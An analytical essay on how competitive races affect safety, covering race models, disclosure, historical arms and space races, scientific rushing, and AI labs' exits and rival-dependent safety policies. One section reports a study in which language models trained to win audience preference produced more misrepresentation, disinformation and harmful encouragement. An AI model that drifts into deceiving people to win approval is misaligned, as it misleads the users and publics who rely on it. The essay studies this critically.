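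Armstrong's model and its logistic successor also count only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tried a version that counts the loser's safety as well, and found that this makes the race more dangerous. If both racers' safety counts equally, a racer's precautions do only half as much to make its own victory safe, but reduce its performance just as much. Equal racers at m = 10 with enmity of 1 then choose a safety of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. The change is smaller with lower enmity, because a racer then also cares how safe the outcome is if it loses, and its precautions make that outcome safer.

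Another doubtful assumption is that racers know how safe they are. Polborn discusses the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real danger was that the scientists had chosen the wrong model. Designers of an early hydrogen bomb made that kind of mistake when they misjudged how one isotope in the fuel would behave, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated. A racer that overestimates its own safety can take far more risk than it intends, whether or not it has a close rival.

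The bomb is also an imperfect example of a race causing recklessness. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* cites the Trinity test of July 1945, which the United States carried out although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany had surrendered in May, so the United States was no longer racing it by the time of the test. The paper also notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Competition with Germany may still explain why the project began and why it moved so fast.

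## How knowledge of rivals changes the danger

The Manhattan Project moved fast partly because the US government did not know how little progress Germany had made. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

A racer acts on what it believes extra performance is worth, and that belief may be wrong. In the earlier race, with a prize of 100, decisiveness (m) of 4 and testing worth 50 a unit, a leader that is 0.74 ahead wins 95 percent of the time. Extra performance is worth only 19 a unit to it, so it keeps its testing. If it wrongly believes that its rival has drawn level, it values extra performance at 100 a unit and gives up testing to protect a lead that was already secure. It also gives up testing if it thinks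 it is equally likely to be 0.74 ahead or level, because extra performance is then worth about 60 a unit on average, which is more than testing.

### Three states of knowledge

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare races where nobody knows any capability, races where each racer knows only its own, and races where all capabilities are public. As before, racers trade safety for performance, and the winner's safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.44, and enmity is 0.9. The comparison is simplest when luck plays no part, the version Armstrong and colleagues solved first.

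When no racer knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning, so a small cut in safety lowers a racer's expected payoff by half the amount of the cut. The cut also lets the racer overtake a rival that would have finished just ahead. Such a close finish is unlikely because capabilities vary widely, so the expected gain is small. The loss and the gain are equal at a safety of 1.44/(2 × 0.9) = 0.8.

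When each racer knows only its own capability, a weak racer expects to lose and therefore risks little by being reckless. In equilibrium, each racer chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.9 (one plus enmity). Stronger racers give up part of their advantage for safety, so everyone's performance falls within less than half the original range. A small cut in safety therefore puts a racer ahead of more than twice as many possible rivals as in the first case. Even a racer with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.76.

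A race is never more dangerous when racers don't know their own capability than when each privately knows its own. The safest privately informed racer chooses a safety level of 1.44 divided by one plus enmity, while uninformed racers choose 1.44 divided by twice enmity. Enmity is at most 1, so the uninformed racers are at least as safe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that this also holds when luck affects who wins.

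Public knowledge can make a race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on what the racers learn. The table gives the chance of disaster for three pairs of racers and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.35 | 20% | 26% | 94% |
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 20% | 79% | 67% |
| Average over all pairs | 20% | 49% | 49% |

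Two strong, closely matched racers are fairly careful when neither knows how strong the other is, but abandon nearly all safety once they find out. If the leader learns that its rival is far behind, it can take every precaution. On average, these two effects almost exactly cancel out at the values chosen here. If capabilities could range up to 3, letting racers know each other's strength would double the risk, from 13 to 27 percent. Racers with this knowledge are likely to produce a reckless winner whenever they are close, whereas without it this is likely only if both are weak, which becomes rare as the range widens.

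Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to the first case, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that extra computing power has a fairly predictable effect on performance.

### How luck changes the comparison

In the first two cases, making the race more decisive never lowers the danger. When nobody is informed, the chance of disaster is zero up to a decisiveness of about 4.8, reaches 11 percent at 10, and approaches 20 percent as the role of luck disappears.

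The danger changes more with the amount of luck when racers know each other's capabilities, because the curve is steepest for close rivals. When two racers know they are equal, the chance of disaster is 56 percent at m = 5, 78 percent at m = 10 and 89 percent at m = 20. Racers that know only their own capability must already allow for a wide range of possible rivals, so a little more luck changes their choices less.

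Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This threshold applies only when the upper limit is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Even with those values, the difference shrinks again in extremely decisive races, since the averages for public and private knowledge meet at 49 percent when luck plays no part. A regulator deciding whether to make developers disclose their progress would need to know how decisive the race is, which nobody can measure well.

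### What the historical cases can show

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public knowledge and a small or large gap.

The race for intercontinental missiles is an example of a contest in which each side knew only its own strength and the gap between them was large. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would give up, but the Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly.

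American estimates of Soviet missile strength were badly wrong. In February 1960, intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they cut their estimate of its current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the Soviet total as four, against 40 American missiles. That agrees with a 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department, that the first Soviet model had only ever had four launchers, but analysts did not know this in September 1961.

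The timing fits the model less well. The United States had 40 missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it learned the truth. Fear of being behind may have started programmes that were then hard to stop, but it cannot easily explain the whole buildup. The number of missiles also doesn't measure how much safety anyone gave up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager distinguish races for a new technology from races to accumulate existing weapons, and much of this buildup was of the second kind.

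Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the space race as their example of a race with public knowledge and a small gap between rivals. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958. This is decent evidence that a visible, close rival makes a state hurry. The evidence that it also makes a state careless is weaker. They mention the Challenger disaster, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

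Sputnik and the missile gap are also hard to separate, because the Soviet Union's public successes helped create the false belief that it had a secret arsenal. The CIA (1975) dates the start of the missile-gap controversy to the intelligence estimate that followed the Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the first two Sputniks. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) likewise attributes the scare to the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight that began that summer.

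Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use South Africa as their example of private knowledge and a small gap between rivals. By their account, it secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. (They call these weapons thermonuclear, but the weapons were simpler fission bombs.) They argue that secrecy kept rivals from racing. But it is unclear who South Africa was racing against, because the only opponents they name are the two superpowers, which were far ahead.

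Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example of a race in which rivals' capabilities are public knowledge and the gap between them is large. Most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and stay out of the race, including Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb. North Korea is an exception, which they attribute to high enmity. But the treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology or the risk of retaliation for building a bomb could also keep states out, whatever they knew about their rivals. The model cannot separate these explanations, because its racers have no option to stay out.

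The atomic bomb is another case, this time about decisiveness. American, German and Soviet physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as success came to look more likely. But Europe had been at war since September 1939, which was reason enough for secrecy. Publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb was also not clearly safer than concealing them.

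None of these cases includes a measure of safety, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose them knowing how they had turned out. They make the model easier to understand, but they hardly test it. The missile gap does support the narrower claim that a state can race hard because of a false belief about its rival.

### Why racers reveal or hide their progress

Khrushchev's boast shows that a racer may also try to influence what its rivals believe. News of a rival's success can encourage the others to continue, because it shows that the project is possible, but it can also discourage them, because it shows that they are behind. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019).

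The competition effect appears in the earlier race, where two firms each pay 4 a month and need a preliminary breakthrough before they can complete an invention worth 100. Each stage takes ten months on average. If the firms can see each other's progress, one firm's breakthrough makes the other quit. By Bimpikis and colleagues' formula, the laggard would stay only if the invention were worth at least 120.

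If the firms can't see each other's progress, neither knows when to quit. After ten months without a breakthrough, a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has already had one. That estimate then stops rising, because every month in which the rival fails to finish is also evidence that the rival is not so far ahead. From then on, the firm searches at half effort until somebody completes the invention.

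The organiser of a contest to get an invention quickly wants laggards to keep working. Bimpikis and colleagues find that the organiser often does best to stay silent for a while and then announce any progress. In a contest between two firms, both may then finish the first stage before either learns that it is behind. When nobody is sure that the project is possible, silence also keeps the firms from being discouraged by each other's failures. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations by 10 percent, worked somewhat like this. Its leaderboard was public, but it also paid annual prizes for progress, and most teams posted their results shortly before the yearly deadline.

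The best disclosure policy also depends on how the organiser divides the prize. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) shows that if the first to succeed takes the whole prize, announcing success immediately works best. Hiding successes and sharing the prize can sometimes produce even more innovation.

All these organisers want more effort from competitors. A government worried about a dangerous technology might want less, and so might prefer laggards to learn early that they are behind, provided they would then quit rather than take more risks to catch up.

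Without an organiser, the racers decide for themselves what to disclose. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), two firms race to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an old method or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret. If the firm patents the method, the rival knows to stop looking for it and can fall back on the old one, so it will pay less for a licence. Secrecy leaves the rival wasting time on a search that the first firm has already finished.

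Suppose that racing costs each firm 1 a month and that, on average, the old method takes 24 months, finding the new method takes 12, and using it takes another 4. Suppose too that a prior-use defence lets a firm keep using a secret method even if its rival later patents it. With a prize of 100, a firm that finds the new method expects about 85 from patenting and licensing it and 84 from secrecy, so it discloses. With a prize of 300, it expects 257 from disclosure and 259 from secrecy, so it conceals. These margins are small, but when both firms search for the new method, the race takes 9.5 months on average if they keep it secret and 8 if the first to find it shares it.

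Without the prior-use defence, secrecy would be worth only about 232 at the larger prize, because the rival might patent the method and charge the first firm for using it. Kim and Poggi therefore find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and the defence is strong.

A larger prize can thus make racers try harder and also leave them knowing less about each other. In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this secrecy could make a highly decisive race safer and a less decisive one more dangerous. Combining the two models is speculative, since the firms in Kim and Poggi's model have no safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have a harder time slowing down together when they can hide their progress for longer, a disadvantage of secrecy that neither model includes.

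## Which goods are given up, and what has been measured

Most of the models so far have racers give up safety, but the same argument applies to anything else a racer values that gets in the way of winning. Dafoe set out this general idea in 2020 and again in his 2022 chapter, and calls it value erosion. His examples from the world economy include privacy, sustainability, relative equality and competitive markets. For competitive markets, he cites Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

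These examples are hard to judge. A company that wants to avoid being broken up has a reason to talk about foreign rivals whether or not they put it under any pressure. A good can also decline in a competitive economy for reasons unrelated to competition. Governments that face little competition have eroded privacy, for example, and many consumers willingly give it up for cheaper or better services.

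In the long run, value erosion may happen without anyone choosing it. If the companies, countries or AI systems that sacrifice a value keep beating those that hold on to it, the value disappears along with its holders. Dafoe worries that this could permanently lock in bad values.

A common objection is that people have become richer and freer through centuries of military and economic competition. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier upheavals such as the invention of farming. Living standards and liberty did rise after the industrial revolution, perhaps because machines made human labour more productive and states came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. On this account, competition protected people's welfare because looking after them helped a country win. AI could end that protection if it replaces more labour than it assists. This is a conjecture,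 and Dafoe says the mechanism needs much more study.

### When a good is at risk

The marginal rule assumed that testing does nothing for the chance of winning. If customers notice testing and like it, the racer compares two slopes and moves a unit from testing to speed when

prize × (slope for speed − slope for testing) > what a unit of testing is worth in itself.

In the earlier example of two equal rivals, with a prize of 100 and decisiveness (m) of 4, a small amount of extra speed was worth 100 per unit, and testing was worth 50 per unit apart from any effect on winning. A racer in that position keeps its testing if a unit of testing raises its chance of winning at least 50 percent as much as a unit of speed does. This threshold rises to 87.5 percent with a prize of 400 and to 95 percent with a prize of 1,000.

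A large enough prize therefore puts any good at risk, however much the racer cares about it, unless that good improves the chance of winning at least as much as speed does.

Some goods lower a developer's chance of winning even if they use up no resources. Under the logistic function, that chance depends only on the gap in performance, so publishing a method that raises a rival's performance by one unit lowers it as much as losing one unit of the developer's own performance. Openness is therefore at greater risk of being given up than testing. Privacy can be too, where a developer that doesn't use its users' data ends up with a worse product.

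Goods such as safety gain protection when someone whose support affects the outcome can see whether competitors preserve them and rewards or punishes competitors accordingly. Buyers can pay more, and allies can withdraw help from a state that behaves badly. Both the ability to see and the willingness to act are necessary, so a buyer who cares about a product's safety but can't judge it will not pay more for the safer one.

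### Goods that are hard to measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why rewards for one task can damage another. An employee divides time between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable work, the employee spends more time on it and less on the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

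Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus if the unmeasured work is essential and draws on the same time and attention as the measured work. This can hold even when the employer measures the latter perfectly. An employee on a fixed wage has no financial reason to favour one task, and may be willing to divide their time as the employer asks.

Usually nobody can reduce the prize in a race the way an employer can reduce a bonus, because the prize comes from a market or from the balance of power between states. Competition then works like a very large bonus for whatever buyers can measure.

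Safety against rare failures is especially hard to measure. Suppose one product has a one in 1,000 chance of failing badly each year, and another has a one in 10,000 chance. A customer who runs 100 copies for a year has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure with the riskier product and a 99 percent chance with the safer one. After a year without failures, the customer therefore has very little evidence about which product it bought, whereas a difference in speed or price is obvious on the first day.

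### When customers pay for safety

Competition often improves safety. Parents pay more for safer baby products, and car makers advertise their crash protection. This doesn't contradict the argument. The condition above allows for it, because safety that wins customers is part of performance.

Competition can do harm even when outsiders face no risk, which answers a stronger version of the objection. That version is that buyers pay for their own protection but much less for the protection of strangers, so competition would be harmless if each company's risks fell only on itself and its customers. Harm to outsiders does make things worse, but Alder and Birch cut their testing even though each bore the whole loss, because every increase in one racer's chance of winning lowers the other's. Both racers lose by competing in that case, and whether anyone else does depends on what the extra speed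 is good for.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which companies do bear the losses from their mistakes. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the fine or the loss of reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can buy more safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

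In this model safety lowers a firm's costs, and a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose that doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents, that the firms' products are moderately similar (halfway along Tsoy's scale), and that the provider does little training of its own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing firms each choose about 15 percent more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. With ten firms, each chooses twice the amount that would maximise joint profit.

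Yet each of the ten firms does about a third less safety work than each of the two, because it sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents. Making the products more alike also lowers safety at first and then raises it. With two firms, safety is lowest two thirds of the way along the scale of similarity, where each firm does about 8 percent less than it would if the products did not compete. In this model, competition can therefore raise or lower safety spending, depending on which cases are compared.

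The provider's training makes every firm's product safer, so the provider has more reason to invest when there are more firms, and that investment can make up for what the firms cut. But the provider has to bargain for its fees and recovers only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Safety in this market therefore helps a firm win, so competition can protect it. The results provide little evidence about precautions that slow a developer down and mostly benefit people who are not its customers.

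### Scientists who publish too early

Science is a good place to look for the effect, because scientists compete to be first and others can check the quality of their work afterwards. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have an idea at a random time and develop it in secret. Neither knows whether the other has had the idea yet. Waiting makes the work better, but a researcher whose rival publishes first gets nothing.

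Each researcher should wait as long as the value of the work is growing faster than the risk of losing it. Suppose that an idea reaches its full value after 24 months and grows quickly at first and more slowly later. A researcher with no rival would wait the full 24 months. If a rival who has not yet had the idea has about a 5 percent chance of having it in any month, both researchers publish after about 13 months, with 78 percent of the full value. At 10 percent they publish after eight months, with 56 percent. (The example uses one particular growth curve, in which the monthly gain shrinks steadily to zero.)

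Making researchers better at having ideas can lower the quality of what they publish, because each has more reason to fear that a rival will publish first. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that a rise in the number of patents may therefore reflect a fiercer race rather than more productive research. Making researchers better at developing their ideas raises quality, because they gain more by waiting. Bobtcheff and colleagues' best-known example of the dilemma between publishing early and developing an idea further is Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a complete account of natural selection. He agreed to publish a sketch only after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with the same idea in 1858.

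Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a similar theory on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, important projects attract more scientists, which raises the risk of coming second and makes everyone hurry. The most important projects should therefore be done least carefully.

Hill and Stein used 20,434 protein structures from the public Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on measures that scientists can't easily manipulate, such as how much detail the X-ray data contain and how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking. They estimated each project's importance by predicting how often scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of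 predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

About 6 percent of the unimportant projects ended in a race between two teams, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important ones. After collecting their X-ray data, scientists finished the important projects about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. That difference would move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

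Important proteins might be harder to work out, but Hill and Stein found that allowing for protein size reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing important projects can't be the main explanation. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

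Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from publicly funded groups that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The link between a protein's importance and a poor-quality structure was weaker among them, and they spent slightly longer on important proteins. They resemble Holmström and Milgrom's employee on a fixed wage. They also tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, so the comparison is imperfect. But Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists expected. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

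The losses were not permanent, because other scientists usually produced a better structure later. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Developers racing to deploy a dangerous technology might not get a second attempt.

Individual scientists have less at stake than Bobtcheff and colleagues assume in their model. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work at all, although the winners received more attention. Scientists in this field seem to give up a good deal of quality even though the race is far from winner-take-all. Specialists can measure that quality precisely, but this alone did not protect it, because journals and colleagues reward being first.

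### Moral behaviour in 45 experiments

Competition might also make people less honest or less generous. In one experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but later studies disagreed about what this meant. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the question by having 45 research teams each design an experiment. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people recruited online to the experiments.

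In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received ten pence for each. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying could win the bonus. In another design, participants did a tedious task on a computer, and in the competitive version the best performer of 25 won ten pounds. All participants then chose how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

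On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 53 percent of the people who competed behaved less morally than the average person who did not. The effect varied greatly between experimental designs, and the estimates imply that competition would make people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment, however large, is therefore weak evidence.

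The theory of value erosion predicts a bigger effect where bad behaviour helps a person win. Bad behaviour helped in 26 of the designs, including the puzzles, but not in the other 19, including the donations. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets of designs, though they had limited power to detect one. This counts somewhat against the theory. But the prizes were small and the competitors were strangers, so few participants had much reason to give up their principles. The experiments are better evidence that competition does not corrupt people in general than that it has no effect when the stakes are high.

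### Language models that learn to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens to language models when developers train them to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and another language model, playing an audience of 20 characters, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version, and usually won over the audience more often.

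The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | False messages before training | False messages after training |
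|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one social media post, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the news article had said at least 78. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the elections and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

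The paper's headline numbers make the effect look simpler than it is. Its abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For the elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The percentage increases also start from low levels. The largest, 189 percent, corresponds to a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the table.

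The evidence that models gave up honesty in exchange for success is mixed, because the ones that gained most did not consistently become the least honest. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while hardly winning more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. El and Zou also showed some of Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

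The experiment compares models before and after training but does not vary the level of competition, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. It is reasonable evidence that selecting for popularity can reduce honesty without anyone intending it, but it does not show whether stronger competition would reduce honesty more.

### Boeing, Uber and the safety of flying

Dafoe mentions two fatal cases in which commercial pressure appears to have led companies to take excessive risks: Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars. Boeing developed the MAX after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing airliner. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

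Both cases broadly fit the theory. Boeing and Airbus were close rivals that shared most of the market, so the slope should be steep. Airlines can measure an aircraft's fuel use on every flight, but they could not easily see the weakness in the software. Uber was behind and took risks to catch up, then dropped out in 2020 by selling its self-driving business.

But people remember these cases because they ended in deaths, and one can always find disasters that fit a theory. Airbus competed with Boeing for the same customers at the same time and had no comparable disaster with its new model, so competition alone cannot have caused the crashes. Engineering mistakes, weak oversight and poor management could each explain much of what happened, and researchers would need to rule them out before they could say how much the rivalry contributed.

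Aviation as a whole also fits the theory poorly. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet commercial flying has become far safer over the decades. Dafoe himself cites a 2020 study by Hunt that is favourable about the industry's safety institutions. These institutions are unusual. Regulators must approve an aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it, and investigators publish the causes of accidents, so the whole industry can learn who made which mistake. A crash also frightens customers away from the company responsible. Safety therefore greatly improves a company's chance of commercial success, as it does in Tsoy's model.

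These institutions failed to catch the 737 MAX's safety problems before it entered service, though they later punished Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after its second crash. The grounding lasted about twenty months in the United States.

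## What AI companies have done under competition

Unlike aircraft makers, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a new product is ready, so their record should show what competition does where outside checks are weak. Since 2024, several developers have stopped training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some of those still training them have rewritten their safety policies with their rivals in mind.

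### Developers that left the frontier

In March 2024 the start-up Inflection announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Amazon then hired the head of Adept and much of his team, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. In Germany, Aleph Alpha gave up competing on large language models, and in China 01.AI stopped training very large ones.

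| Developer | When it stepped back | Reason its leaders gave | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | It would not try to match companies building the largest computing clusters | Adapted AI for business customers |
| Adept | June 2024 | Raising money for its own large models would have taken attention from its product | Built software agents for businesses |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Frontier training had become too expensive, and other developers' models were good enough to use | Kept running its chatbots |
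| Aleph Alpha | September 2024 | A European language model was not enough of a business by itself | Sold AI tools to companies and governments |
| 01.AI | January 2025 | Only large companies could afford to keep training the largest models | Built products on other developers' models |

All five stopped trying to build the most capable AI but kept competing for customers, often with models that somebody else had paid to train. Companies therefore have a middle option between racing and quitting, and it became more attractive as developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download.

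The stated reasons fit the theory of exit, in which a racer leaves when its expected winnings no longer cover the cost of taking part. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the chips and energy for GPT-4 cost about $40 million. Four more years of growth at that rate would raise the cost to $1.3 billion. A developer has to pay again for each new generation of models, so it can still save money by stopping.

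In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 5, four racers could stay. A single year of such growth would raise the entry cost to 12 and leave room for only two. But if the prize grew just as fast, all four would stay. Investors have kept putting more money into the remaining labs, presumably because they think the prize has grown too. That may be why the field has not shrunk to two companies. Staying slightly behind the frontier can also be much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost less than 6 million dollars, not counting earlier research.

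The exits are weaker evidence of competitive pressure than they seem, because leaving paid well. Press reports put Microsoft's payments in the Inflection deal at about 650 million dollars and Google's in the Character.AI deal at about 2.7 billion. A racer that quits in the contest models gets nothing, but these founders and investors could choose a large, certain sum over an uncertain chance at the frontier, and some might have done so even in a much calmer race. When Birch quit the raffle, Alder gained only a slightly better chance of winning, whereas these deals also gave Microsoft and Google the departing developers' best researchers, who could help them race faster.

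Public statements don't reliably show when a company is dropping out of the race. When rumours spread in October 2024 that some Chinese start-ups had abandoned pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, 01.AI's founder Kai-Fu Lee insisted that his company would not. Three months later he confirmed that it had stopped training the largest models. Another Chinese start-up, Baichuan, narrowed its work to medicine, while Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax continued to train large models. All of these firms faced American limits on chip exports as well as competition, so it is unclear how many would have stayed in the race with better access to chips.

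### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The remaining developers' safety policies give some evidence of what they gave up, which the exits do not. A frontier safety policy is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is dangerous and what protection it then needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three have all written about their rivals in their policies.

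In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise was meant to avoid a final race with too little time for safety.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the new version appeared.

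The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a rival's unprotected model will already help anyone plan an attack, one more model with weak safeguards may add little danger. With accidents, each system adds its own risk. If the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 1 percent chance, the combined risk is about 11 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own risk was 9 percent, it would still be safer than the rival, but the combined risk would be about 18 percent. The condition about overall risk should rule that out, but the framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether the condition is met.

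Google DeepMind once warned that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* no longer includes that explicit warning, but it keeps the premise that some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic's policy changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole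 industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to pressure it expected. This fits Dafoe's point that perceived gains from being ahead are enough to start a race.

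Some commitments remain, but they depend on where Anthropic stands relative to its competitors. The table summarises an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The table's first two rows concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | What it commits to |
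|---|---|
| Clearly ahead, with no competitor about to build such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
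| Competitors are close and at least one has weak protections | No specific commitment, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

This closely resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety and stops when the lead runs out. Anthropic had behaved this way before, when it held back an early version of its assistant Claude in 2022 and released it in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The last row describes the position where the model predicts the deepest cuts to safety, and the company has left itself free to decide what to do there.

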